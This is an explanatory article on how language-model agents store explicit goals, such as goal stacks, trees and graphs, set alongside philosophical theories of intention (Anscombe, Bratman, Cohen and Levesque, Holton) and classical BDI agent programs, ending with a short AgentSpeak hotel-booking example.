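# Goal stacks and explicit goals in language-model agents

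## What does it mean for an agent to have explicit goals?

A language-model agent is a computer program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back to it. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, only reads and produces text, but an agent can use that text to search the web, edit files or buy a train ticket.

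Some agents also keep a written record of what they are trying to achieve. The record may be a short list or a goal hierarchy, in which some goals serve others. Designers add these records mainly to keep a long task on course and to decide which old text the model still needs, though people can read them too. Programs that planned the movements of robots worked through stored goals in a similar way around 1970, long before language models.

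### The agent loop

The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that runs its tools and stores its records. At each step, the scaffold builds a prompt from the instructions, the task and the history so far. The model replies with an action, such as a search query or a command. The scaffold carries out the action and gets a result, called an observation. It then adds both to the next prompt and calls the model again.

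Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HiAgent*, a paper on agent memory, write this loop as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action:

$$\pi(a_t \mid I, o_t, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}, \ldots, a_0, o_0)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is the latest observation, and $I$ is the instructions, including any worked examples and a description of the environment. The loop runs until the agent completes the task or reaches a step limit.

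The formula has no separate term for a goal, so the agent's goal can appear only inside $I$ or in the history. That matters because the model's interface is stateless. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so whatever should guide step 40 has to be in the text the model reads at step 40. This text, called the context, has a maximum length. In the standard design that Hu and colleagues describe, the scaffold keeps every action and observation in the context, which becomes long and repetitive on a long task. Many scaffolds therefore use context compression, summarising or deleting earlier text, which can remove a goal that the agent mentioned once, thirty steps ago.

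Many studies of agents run this loop in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020). The agent reads a description of a room and a goal such as "put a pan on the dining table", then types commands to move around, open cupboards and pick up, clean, heat or cool objects. There are six types of task, and 134 of the test tasks take place in rooms that do not appear in the training tasks. Strong models now leave little room for improvement on these tasks. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent with no added memory completed 78.4% of its tasks and the best designs completed 97.8%.

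### Where a goal can sit

If a user asks an agent to book a hotel for a conference, the goal exists at least in the user's request. A scaffold can preserve that request by keeping it at the top of every prompt, but the request states only the broad aim and doesn't show which part of the job the agent has reached.

A goal can also appear in the model's passing reasoning. Before acting, the model may write that it first needs the venue's address. This goal is in plain text, but it is one line among thousands. Nothing marks it as finished when the model finds the address, and the next context compression may remove it.

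The scaffold can instead store the goal in a separate record and copy it into the prompt when needed. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes records that contain an identifier, an objective, an optional condition for when to act, a label for one-off or recurring goals, and references to the observations that support the goal. The goal stays pending until the agent resolves it, even if the user never mentions it again, and the scaffold protects the supporting observations from routine deletion. A new record must be based on evidence that the user has the goal, not just on the agent's ability to do something.

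Finally, a goal may exist only in the network's internal activity, the numbers the model computes to produce its next word. For example, a model might consistently choose cheap hotels even though no text mentions price. Researchers have to infer such a goal from the model's behaviour or from measurements inside the network.

An explicit goal is one that is in the stored record. The four places may not agree. For example, the record may contain "find the venue's address" while the model is comparing breakfast menus.

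### A goal stack for a hotel booking

A goal stack is a goal hierarchy in which the agent works only on the most recently added goal and removes that goal first. Adding a goal is called pushing, and removing one is called popping. The broadest goal is at the bottom and the most immediate one is at the top.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for the conference from 12 to 15 May, within walking distance of the venue and for at most 180 euros a night. The table shows the stack after three pushes. Each goal has a purpose, a reason for pursuing it now, and an exit condition, a stated test for when the agent has achieved the goal or should give it up. Zeng and colleagues ask for the same three items in the prompt they use to maintain their agent's stack.

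| Push | Purpose | Reason | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (top) | Find the venue's address | The request does not include it, and the agent needs it to measure walking distance | Success: the organisers' website gives an address. Failure: neither the website nor the user can supply one |
| 2 | Choose a hotel | The agent cannot book until it has a particular hotel in mind | Success: one hotel has a free room within the price and distance limits. Failure: no hotel within walking distance qualifies |
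| 1 (bottom) | Book a hotel for the conference | The user asked for it | Success: the hotel confirms all three nights. Failure: no booking within the limits is possible, or the user cancels |

The agent now works only on the address. It finds the address on the conference website, which meets the exit condition at the top of the stack, so the scaffold pops that goal. Two goals remain, and the agent goes back to choosing a hotel, now able to measure distances from the address. Because the address is not on the stack, it has to remain elsewhere in the context, either in the original search result or in a summary of it.

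Opening the website is an action that serves a goal, so it gets no entry of its own. Zeng and colleagues insist on this distinction, and also on exit conditions that can be met. "Find the best possible hotel" would be a poor goal, since the agent could search forever. They treat a setback as neither success nor failure. If the website fails to load, the agent still needs the address, and it may push a fourth goal, such as finding the organisers' invitation, on top of the third.

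### What a stack cannot express

Now suppose the user also wants a train ticket. Neither booking is a step toward the other, so neither goal belongs on top of the other, and a stack cannot show two goals side by side. Zeng and colleagues' prompt lets the agent either push one broader goal that covers both, such as arranging the trip, or push only the hotel for now. If it pushes only the hotel, the agent has to find the train ticket later in the user's request or some other part of the context, because that goal is not on the stack.

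A goal tree removes this limit. Each goal can have several subgoals, so "arrange the trip" can sit above both the hotel and the train. A stack corresponds to a single path through the tree, from the root to the current goal. A tree can also distinguish subgoals that are all necessary from subgoals that are alternatives. *Full Automation of Goal-driven LLM Dialog Threads* (Tarau, 2023) describes an early language-model program built around this difference. The program alternates between AND-steps, which split a task into parts, and OR-steps, which list different ways of making progress, down to a chosen depth. For the conference trip, an AND-step could consist of choosing a room and paying for it, and an OR-step could list staying in a hotel and renting a flat.

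Trees represent shared subgoals poorly because each goal has only one parent. If both the hotel booking and the train booking depend on checking the conference dates, the designer has to enter the date check twice or attach it to one branch and hope the other can use the result. A dependency graph allows one goal to serve several others, with a link from each goal to whatever depends on it. The agent can then work out which goals are ready to start, and a scaffold that runs several models at once can assign those goals to different models in parallel. However, the agent needs a rule for choosing among ready goals, which a stack supplies automatically, and a careless update can make two goals depend on each other, so that neither can start.

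A flat to-do list is the simplest record and the easiest to read. It can hold the hotel, the train and the venue's address, possibly in order, but it doesn't record what each item is for. If the user cancels the hotel, the list doesn't show that the search for the venue's address is now pointless. The hotel stack records the purpose of the search by placing it on top of the goal it serves.

### Origins in early AI

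The goal stack comes from attempts to write a program that could solve problems in general. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented what became known as the General Problem Solver. Its central method, means-ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, picks an action that would reduce the difference, and sets a subgoal of reaching a situation where that action is possible. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) adapted the method for a robot that moved boxes. STRIPS put each new subgoal at the front of a goal list and worked on the front item first, so the main goal came last. In one worked example the list grows to three goals, from front to back: the condition for moving the robot to a box, the condition for pushing that box, and the main goal, which concerns the positions of two boxes. Two cognitive architectures (general programs for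 modelling thought), Soar and ACT-R, also used goal stacks. The first version of Soar dates to 1982 (*Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems*, 2019). When Soar cannot choose its next operation, it creates a substate for working on that difficulty and removes the substate once the difficulty is resolved (Laird, 2022, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*). ACT-R once had a built-in goal stack, but its current version uses a goal buffer, a single slot for the current goal.

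One difference between STRIPS and today's agents is the exit test. STRIPS expressed its goals in formal logic and used a theorem prover to check whether a goal held in its model of the world. The language-model agent of Zeng and colleagues has exit conditions in ordinary English, and a language model reads the conversation to judge whether the agent has met them. This allows goals that are hard to write in logic, but the judgement can be wrong in ways that a proof cannot.

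Psychologists came to doubt the stack as a model of human memory. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) argue that researchers studying how people break down problems had assumed, for convenience, that suspended goals would always be available when needed. People systematically forget certain goals, and when a task does not force a last-in, first-out order, they choose goals in idiosyncratic orders. Altmann and Trafton switched off ACT-R's stack and treated goals like any other memory, with the most active one directing behaviour. Their simulation reproduced people's timing and errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. This work undercuts the argument that agents should have goal stacks because people do, but it does not count against using a stack in software, where stored goals do not fade.

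### Inspectability, persistence and revisability

A goal record can be useful in three ways. It is inspectable if an observer can read the agent's goals from it, persistent if the goals last and keep guiding action, and revisable if the goals change when they should. A record can have any one of these properties without the others.

The hotel stack is inspectable if someone can open and read it. This does not establish how faithful it is, meaning how closely the agent's stated goals or reasons match what produces its behaviour. To check that, an observer also needs other evidence, such as the action log, which is the scaffold's record of what the agent did.

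For a goal to persist, an agent must do more than store it. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) reviews how far modern agents have adopted mechanisms from the older architectures, and grades each mechanism from D0, a mere resemblance, to D4, a control rule that improves with experience. Its example of D2 is a stored intention record, which exists as a data structure but doesn't automatically affect what the agent does. At D3, a definite trigger carries out the control action. The hotel stack would reach only D2 if the scaffold saved it to a file and never consulted it again. The agent could then drift into reserving restaurants even though every goal was still in the file.

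An agent that rewrites its goals after every failed web page will get nowhere, but it still has to be able to revise them, or it will book a room for a conference that has moved online. A goal stack can make revision harder. In Zeng and colleagues' design, the model checks goals from the top down and stops at the first one that is still open. If the conference moves online while the agent is looking for the venue's address, the bottom goal no longer serves a purpose. But the top goal may still look achievable, and an agent following the rule literally would then keep the whole stack.

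Philosophers who study intention have examined the balance between sticking to a plan and reconsidering it, and older agent programs with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions built that balance into code. This is still unusual in language-model agents. Fan and Lan examined 42 systems and mechanisms published up to late July 2026. They found precedents for persistent intentions, for reconsideration and for the authority to change the agent's method while it was running, but no case that combined all three. Their sample was selective, so a working combination may exist outside it, and they report no independent check of their grading.

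## What is an intention, and why would a planner need one?

People use the word "intention" in three ways. "I'm going to book a hotel" expresses an intention for the future. Someone who books a hotel on purpose acts intentionally. If they book it to be near a conference, they also act with a further intention. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, separated these uses and looked for what connects them. The philosopher Michael Bratman later built a theory around intentions for the future, and designers of agent programs adopted it.

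### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which an answer can give a reason for acting. She denies that calling an action intentional mentions any extra feature, such as an inner event that accompanies it. Her definition also connects the three uses of the word "intention". Holton's lecture notes, *Wittgenstein & His Successors*, quote her example of someone going upstairs. Asked why, the person can reply "I am going to fetch my camera", "I am fetching my camera" or "in order to fetch my camera", and it makes no difference which.

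Someone asked "Why are you doing that?" can reject the question. A guest who shuts a window may not know that this locks out the cat. Asked why they are locking out the cat, they reply that they didn't know they were, so they shut the window intentionally but do not lock out the cat intentionally. The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements. "I was startled" explains why someone knocked a cup off a table, but it gives a cause and not a reason for doing it. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" does accept the question, and an idle action can still be intentional. But Anscombe argues that there would be no such thing as intentional action if people only ever gave that answer, so some actions must have chains of reasons behind them.

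Anscombe's main example of a chain is a man working a pump. Asking "Why?" at each step shows that he is moving his arm up and down to pump water, pumping to fill the water supply of a house, and filling it to poison the people who live there. She treats these as four descriptions of one action, in a fixed order. Each later description gives an intention with which he does what the earlier ones describe.

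The hotel stack has the same order. Reading it from top to bottom gives the answer to each successive "Why?" The agent wants the venue's address in order to choose a hotel, and it is choosing a hotel in order to book one. It pushed the goals in the opposite order. The encyclopaedia entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (Thompson, 1998) describes the same reversal in Anscombe's account, where the agent reasons from end to means and the question "Why?" traces that reasoning backwards.

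For Anscombe, the chain describes an order in what the man is doing, and he need never have gone through it in his mind. He also can't make the chain true just by stating it. If he says he is doing one thing in order to bring about another, he must treat the objection "but that won't bring it about" as a threat to his having that intention. An agent that accepts that an address isn't on a website, but keeps reading the site "to find the address", fails this test regardless of what its stack contains.

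She also describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But Thompson explains that if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should correct what is in the basket. An agent's stored goals are supposed to work like the shopper's list, and its action log works like the detective's.

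### Desires, intentions and limited time

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejects the attempt by many philosophers to explain intention through desire and belief alone. On the view he rejects, a man who raises his arm intending to hail a cab wants to hail a cab, believes that raising his arm will do it, and raises his arm because of that desire and belief. An intention to fly home on Sunday would be some similar combination. Bratman describes people as "planning creatures" who settle questions in advance and sometimes choose between options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. The choice changes something that their desires and beliefs do not capture.

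A person's intentions also have to fit together in a way that desires don't. It isn't irrational for Bratman to want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, even if he knows he has no time for both. But if he intends to do both while knowing this, he has made a mistake, because people make further plans that rely on their intentions.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance instead of deciding when the time comes. The article summarises his argument from the book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). The first reason is that thinking takes time and effort, so a person who decides early can act later without working everything out on the spot. The second is that deciding early makes coordination easier. If he has settled on flying home on Sunday, he can arrange the rest of his weekend around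 the flight, and his wife can plan to meet him.

The argument from limited time also applies to machines. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, compared a real agent with the ideal agent of decision theory, which always picks the action with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes. An agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps recalculate this at every instant, but a real agent needs time to calculate, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. Designers of most planning programs of the period avoided this problem by assuming that nothing would change while the program planned. Bratman and colleagues proposed instead that an agent's existing plans should limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

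### How plans guide reasoning

The plans in this theory are partial. A lecturer may have decided to give a lecture in the morning and collect a child from school in the afternoon, but left part of the day open. She may also intend to buy a book on the way back without having decided which route to take or which credit card to use. This second kind of gap makes plans hierarchical, because she chooses the end first and the means later. Planning in great detail would waste effort, since she cannot foresee everything that will happen before she gets to the shop.

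A partial plan raises problems about how to achieve it, rules out incompatible options, and guides the agent's attempts to carry it out. In Bratman's example, his intention to fly home on Sunday evening raises the problem of getting from the hotel to the airport. An afternoon limousine would solve it, but he also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he doesn't consider the limousine further. A cab and a bus both remain possible, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. His desires still matter, but he uses them to compare two options rather than every possible way of spending a Sunday.

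Suppose someone decides to take a cab at six. When they see that it is six, they will normally try to take one. A desire for another drink might have outweighed a mere desire for a cab, but an intention normally controls what the person does. It also leads them to adjust as they act, so someone who intends to hit a target and learns that it has moved will normally change their aim.

Two norms keep this system working, consistency and means-end coherence. Consistency requires that an agent could carry out all its plans together if its beliefs were true. Leaving plans partial makes this easier. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the method of payment open. Means-end coherence requires the agent to fill in a plan with whatever steps it believes it needs to have settled by now. On Friday the traveller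 can leave the journey to the airport undecided, but if it is time to leave and he still has no idea how to get there, his plan is incoherent.

Bratman uses the consistency norm to argue that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do that very thing. In his example, he plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but each shot is difficult and there is a reward for hitting either, so it makes sense to try for both. He hits target 1 in the way he was trying to and through his own skill, so he seems to have hit it intentionally. But if this means that he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he was trying just as hard for that one. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he couldn't fulfil together, which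 is irrational, even though his strategy was reasonable.

One objection is that all the player did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. Bratman replies that the player was watching and aiming at each target separately, and that he stopped because he saw that target 1 had been hit. On Bratman's account, an agent trying two routes that it knows it cannot both complete should record an intention to try each route, not to complete each.

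### Stability

If the traveller reconsidered every hour whether to fly home, his plan would save him no thought and his wife couldn't rely on it. Intentions therefore have to be stable, meaning the agent keeps them by default and resists reconsidering them. But an agent plans with incomplete knowledge, so some new information should change its mind.

Bratman and colleagues designed an agent with separate mechanisms for these two needs. A compatibility filter checks each new option against the agent's existing plans and normally blocks options that conflict with them. A filter override specifies which kinds of problem or opportunity are important enough for the agent to consider a conflicting option anyway. If an option triggers the override, the agent compares it with the existing intention and may still keep that intention.

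They illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a terminal with a broken display. It assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, plans to replace the tube and brings a new one. The table shows six ways the visit could go.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result | Did this pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | Rosie turns it up, which costs far less than a new tube | Yes |
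| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but deciding takes more time than it is worth | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Rosie replaces it as planned | No |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Rosie uses its own tube, as it would have done anyway | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two would be easy | No | Rosie misses a cheap improvement | No |
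| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would take time from important work | No | Rosie uses the worse tube and gets on with its other jobs | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses a tube it would have rejected if it had deliberated, and Bratman and colleagues do not count this as a fault. No override could get all six cases right, because the agent would have to know the result of deliberating before deciding whether to deliberate. A designer can only choose which mistakes to risk. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider when a cheaper repair comes up, but it should usually carry on when the choice is between two tubes that differ very little.

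People mostly decide by habit when to reconsider an intention, since they would get stuck if they kept deliberating about whether to deliberate. In Bratman's 1992 article, someone on the way to the theatre has to reconsider if they learn that they can't attend the performance, but not if they learn of another reason to go. Other facts, such as a higher ticket price, might justify a change of plan but might not be worth the effort of reconsidering. In these cases, Bratman considers it reasonable to follow a habit of carrying on if the habit serves the person's rational desires well enough over time, even on an evening when reconsidering would have led to a different choice.

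Bratman's view resembles the view in ethics that people should follow the rules with the best overall consequences, and it faces a similar objection. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked why anyone who cares about consequences should obey such a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. Bratman avoids the problem by limiting his claim. If someone can clearly see that changing course would be better, even after allowing for the time and effort of reconsidering, they have to reconsider, unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgement.

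The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this limit. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill but won't kill you. You will get the money before it is time to drink, so by then you will have no reason to drink. Edward McClennen argues that you should be the kind of person who drinks it anyway, because only such a person can form the intention and win the money. Bratman disagrees, since by the afternoon drinking would obviously be silly. But he suggests that McClennen's approach might suit the design of an artificial planner, because designers can build in whatever policy works best overall without having to give the agent a reason to drink.

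### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

Bratman describes stability in terms of habits and reasonable responses, which a programmer can't directly use. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, expressed commitment in formal logic by stating when an agent may drop a goal. Their central concept is a persistent goal:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(x,p) \equiv{}& \text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p) \;\wedge\; \text{BEL}(x,\neg p) \\
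&\wedge\; \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\; \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x$ is the agent and $p$ is a statement that the agent wants to make true. $\text{BEL}$ means that the agent believes something, and $\text{LATER}\,p$ means that $p$ is false now but will become true. $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ will never be true. $\text{BEFORE}(a,b)$ means that if $b$ ever becomes true, $a$ must become true first. In words, the agent has the goal that $p$ will become true, believes that $p$ isn't true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that $p$ has become true or that $p$ never will.

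For the hotel, let $p$ be "the user has a room for all three nights, within the price and distance limits". The agent starts out believing that this is false. A full hotel does not release it from the goal, as long as it thinks another might have a room. There are two ways out:

- The agent believes it has succeeded, for example because a hotel has confirmed the booking.
- The agent believes success is impossible, because no room within the limits will ever become available.

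Both conditions depend on what the agent believes, so a misread email can end the search as effectively as a real confirmation.

Now suppose that the conference moves online. The user has no room, and rooms are still available, so neither condition applies and the agent has to go on looking. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, a paper on agents that represent beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) separately, describe such an agent as fanatically committed. Cohen and Levesque also define a relativised version, which ties the goal to a background reason $q$. It replaces the last part of the definition with:

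$$\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\neg q),\; \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\big)$$

This adds a third way out:

- The agent believes that the reason for the goal no longer holds.

If $q$ is "the user is travelling to the conference", the agent may drop the booking when it learns that the conference has moved online. The condition "or the user cancels" at the bottom of the hotel stack has a similar purpose.

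Only two of the three conditions force the agent to drop its goal. In Cohen and Levesque's logic an agent cannot have a goal that conflicts with its beliefs, so it must drop the goal if it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. Believing that $q$ is false only permits it to do so. A designer who wants the agent to stop booking hotels for cancelled trips has to add a rule requiring it. The definition also sets no limit on time or effort. An agent that thinks a suitable room might eventually turn up must keep looking, however long this takes, unless the designer includes a limit in $q$. Later programs used different strategies for deciding when to give up, and researchers have compared them experimentally.

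### Expected side effects

When the agent books the hotel, it expects the user's bank balance to fall, but it doesn't intend this. Bratman examines the distinction using two bomber pilots, in a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints. Both pilots want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children inside, in order to terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory next to a school. He knows that the bombs will also kill the children, and after worrying about this a great deal, he has decided that destroying the factory is worth it. Both pilots expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends to kill them.

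The three jobs of an intention explain the difference. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, a problem Strategic Bomber doesn't need to solve. Another operation that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school conflicts with Terror Bomber's plan, but Strategic Bomber could welcome it. And if the children move to another building, Terror Bomber has to change his target, while Strategic Bomber would still bomb the factory.

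Cohen and Levesque's formalism also separates intended results from foreseen ones. If Strategic Bomber learns that the school is empty, he stops expecting any deaths and has no reason to cause them some other way. The deaths were not a persistent goal, because he was never committed to them. Similarly, if the hotel turns out to be free, the booking agent doesn't look for something else to spend the money on.

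In Anscombe's pump example, the man might know about the poison but say that he doesn't care about it and is only doing his job. That kind of answer wouldn't make the poisoning intentional, though Anscombe also asks whether a person can settle what their intentions are just by saying so. The bomber cases suggest that an observer can check by seeing whether the man does anything to make the poisoning succeed, such as pumping harder when too little poison gets through.

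Many people think the distinction matters morally. Under the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral philosophy, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Anscombe held that killing innocent people as a means is always murder, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the bomber cases leave out too much about what the pilots believe. If both pilots have the same beliefs about what would weaken the enemy, it is unclear why Terror Bomber chooses to attack the school at all, and that unjustified choice might explain why he seems worse. This objection challenges the moral principle, but Bratman is mainly interested in the psychological distinction, which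 could be sound even if the principle is wrong.

The distinction also limits what we can learn from a list of goals. Strategic Bomber's plan would include bombs, a factory and the enemy's war effort, but someone who read only the plan would not learn that he expected to kill children and had accepted it.

### Can a decision create a reason?

Philosophers call one objection to the view that an intention is a reason to act the bootstrapping objection, after the idea of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps. Suppose you have no reason to walk home by the river and no reason not to, and you decide to do it. On this view, you now have one reason in favour and none against, so you ought to walk by the river. That seems wrong, because it is hard to see how making up your mind could create a reason out of nothing. The view is even less attractive when the decision is foolish, since deciding to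 do something stupid would give you a reason to do it.

The planning theory holds that past decisions affect what it is rational to do next. This raises a serious problem, because deciding to do something foolish could then seem to make it sensible. Bratman replies that intentions are not ordinary reasons. When a traveller who has decided to fly compares a cab with a bus to the airport, he weighs speed and cost but adds no extra weight for having decided to fly. The decision determines what he is comparing. It makes ways of getting to the airport relevant and rules out those that would clash with his other plans. Bratman calls this a "framework reason", and its force comes from how well the whole practice of planning serves the person's rational desires. A foolish decision therefore doesn't make the later action reasonable, because the person must have been reasonable to form the intention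 and reasonable not to reconsider it since.

Another way to avoid bootstrapping is to ignore the intention and derive the reasons for the means from the reasons for the end. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, points out that this goes wrong when someone has several acceptable options. If two hotels are equally good and you choose the one by the station, the reasons for the other hotel are as strong as before. On this view, asking the other hotel for a room would make just as much sense, even though you don't intend to stay there. Your choice must therefore matter somehow, but it is hard to explain how without letting it create reasons from nothing.

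Philosophers still disagree about whether intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, describes three positions. Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard hold that it does. T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang hold that intentions affect a person's reasons only as tie-breakers, when the person has sufficient reason for more than one option. Bratman and John Broome reject both views because of bootstrapping. Brunero sides with the objection and offers a new version that also applies to the tie-breaker view. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, concludes that every version of Broome's argument fails.

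Bratman has also revised his own defence. Planning may be useful in general, but this doesn't fully explain why someone should follow its norms on an occasion when doing so brings no benefit. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, accepts this and adds that consistency, coherence and stability are tied to governing one's own life, both at a given moment and over time. This makes the theory more demanding, because it now depends on a person having reason to be self-governing. The simpler case for building plans into a machine doesn't need this addition, because it rests on limited time and the need to coordinate. A designer can judge that case by how well the machine performs.

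### Holton on resolutions

Most of Bratman's examples involve new information, but sometimes the facts stay the same and the person's desires change. Richard Holton gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit soon, but each time finds that the next cigarette will give great pleasure and do very little harm. A smoker who always acts on their strongest desire will keep putting off quitting. This can happen even if they want to quit more than they want any particular cigarette, because each time it seems possible to smoke this one and still quit soon.

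Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, argues that people deal with this by forming resolutions, which are intentions designed partly to withstand desires they expect to have later. If you intend to eat at one restaurant and then feel like going to another, changing your mind makes you fickle at worst. If you resolve to stop smoking and give in at the first craving, you are weak-willed, because the resolution was meant to keep you from doing that. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. Sometimes revising a resolution is reasonable. Suppose you resolve to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and after one day your thirst is far worse than you had imagined. Carrying on would be stubborn, and having a drink would not be weak-willed.

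Temptation can change a person's judgement as well as their desires. When offered the cigarette, the smoker may sincerely think it would be best to have one more. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe the puzzle this creates: smoking looks rational given the person's present beliefs and desires, but irrational given their resolution. Holton's answer, as *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) summarises it, is that a resolution gives the person a reason not to reconsider. It doesn't have to give them an extra reason to refuse the cigarette, so Holton need not claim that the decision made smoking any worse. The smoker can rationally refuse because it is rational for them not to reconsider, even though they would give in if they did.

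This fits Bratman's exception for people with a special reason to distrust their own judgement. If someone predicted yesterday that a craving would make smoking seem like a good idea, they have such a reason today.

Advice not to reopen the question doesn't help a smoker who has already started to reconsider. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* proposes that they should pay attention to the disagreement between their present and past judgements, much as they might to a disagreement with another person. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) questions a different part of the account. Philosophers often analyse a resolution as an intention to quit smoking and a second intention not to let temptation overturn the first. Temptation makes the reasons for smoking especially vivid, and the paper argues that the reasons behind the second intention will be too weak to compete with them.

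## How do classical agent programs store intentions?

Bratman argued that planners with limited time need partial plans to guide their later reasoning. In the 1980s, researchers at SRI International, a California research institute, built a robot controller around this idea. They also took part in a Stanford research group with Bratman, Cohen, Israel and Pollack. Their work led to a family of BDI programs, which keep beliefs, desires and intentions in separate data structures.

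### The Procedural Reasoning System

In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987), Georgeff and Lansky describe the controller, which they named the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). Most planning programs of the time worked out a complete sequence of actions before the robot moved. Georgeff and Lansky point out that nobody can plan a drive to the airport this way, because drivers only learn which lane to take once they are on the road. The older programs could repair a plan for a fixed goal, but they couldn't put that goal aside for something more urgent.

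PRS has a database of beliefs, a set of current goals and a library of procedures. Each procedure has a condition that specifies when it is useful and a body that sets out its steps. PRS puts each procedure it chooses on a stack of active procedures, and Georgeff and Lansky regard this stack as the system's current intentions.

Most of the steps are subgoals, not movements. To go to another room, for example, the robot has to plan a path, leave its current room and follow the path. It can adopt this procedure without knowing how it will get through the door, and it looks for a way to leave only when it reaches that step. The stack therefore holds the kind of partial, hierarchical plan that Bratman describes.

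Georgeff and Lansky demonstrated PRS on a robot called Flakey, which played an astronaut's assistant on an imaginary space station. Flakey planned a route, found its way through the corridors and stopped when something blocked its path completely. When a person typed in a report of a faulty jet, Flakey interrupted its journey and followed a diagnostic procedure from NASA's space shuttle. The researchers did not compare PRS with another controller.

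### Why store the intention at all?

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, use a program that schedules aircraft landings to explain why an agent needs three data structures. The program needs stored beliefs because it can't measure the wind everywhere at once. It needs desires because it has several objectives that may conflict. The reason for storing intentions is less obvious, because the program could calculate the best landing order from its beliefs and desires.

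If a program that schedules aircraft landings recalculated whenever the wind changed, it would run into the problem of limited time that Bratman and colleagues raised. An ordinary program would carry out its first answer to the end, even if an aircraft could no longer land on time. To avoid both problems, the program has to store its choice, which Rao and Georgeff call an intention, and reconsider it only after a potentially important change. They assume that the program can recognise important changes instantly, without repeating the calculation that storing the choice is meant to avoid.

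"BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice" (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) first describes an idealised program that reasons in formal logic. In each cycle, the program lists its options, adopts some as intentions, acts, reads new events, and drops any intentions it has achieved or now considers impossible. The paper acknowledges that this program is impractical because its logical proofs might never finish. The practical version stores only simple facts about the present and chooses from plans that people have already written. It represents each intention as a stack of plans, much as ordinary software tracks which function called which.

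OASIS, an air traffic system built on these principles, had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind. Up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once. When Rao and Georgeff described it, the system was in trials at Sydney airport with live radar data.

### One cycle of the interpreter

Rao also designed AgentSpeak, a small programming language for BDI programs. Jason is a popular platform that runs a variant of it. Bordini and Hübner, in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, set out formal rules for how Jason's interpreter, the part that executes the program, handles plans and failures. Four plans are enough for a simple version of the hotel agent:

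```
+!book_hotel   : travelling(user)    <- !choose_hotel; reserve_room.
+!choose_hotel : true                <- !find_address; compare_hotels.
+!find_address : website(W)          <- open(W); copy_address.
-!find_address : organiser_email(E)  <- ask_for_address(E).
```

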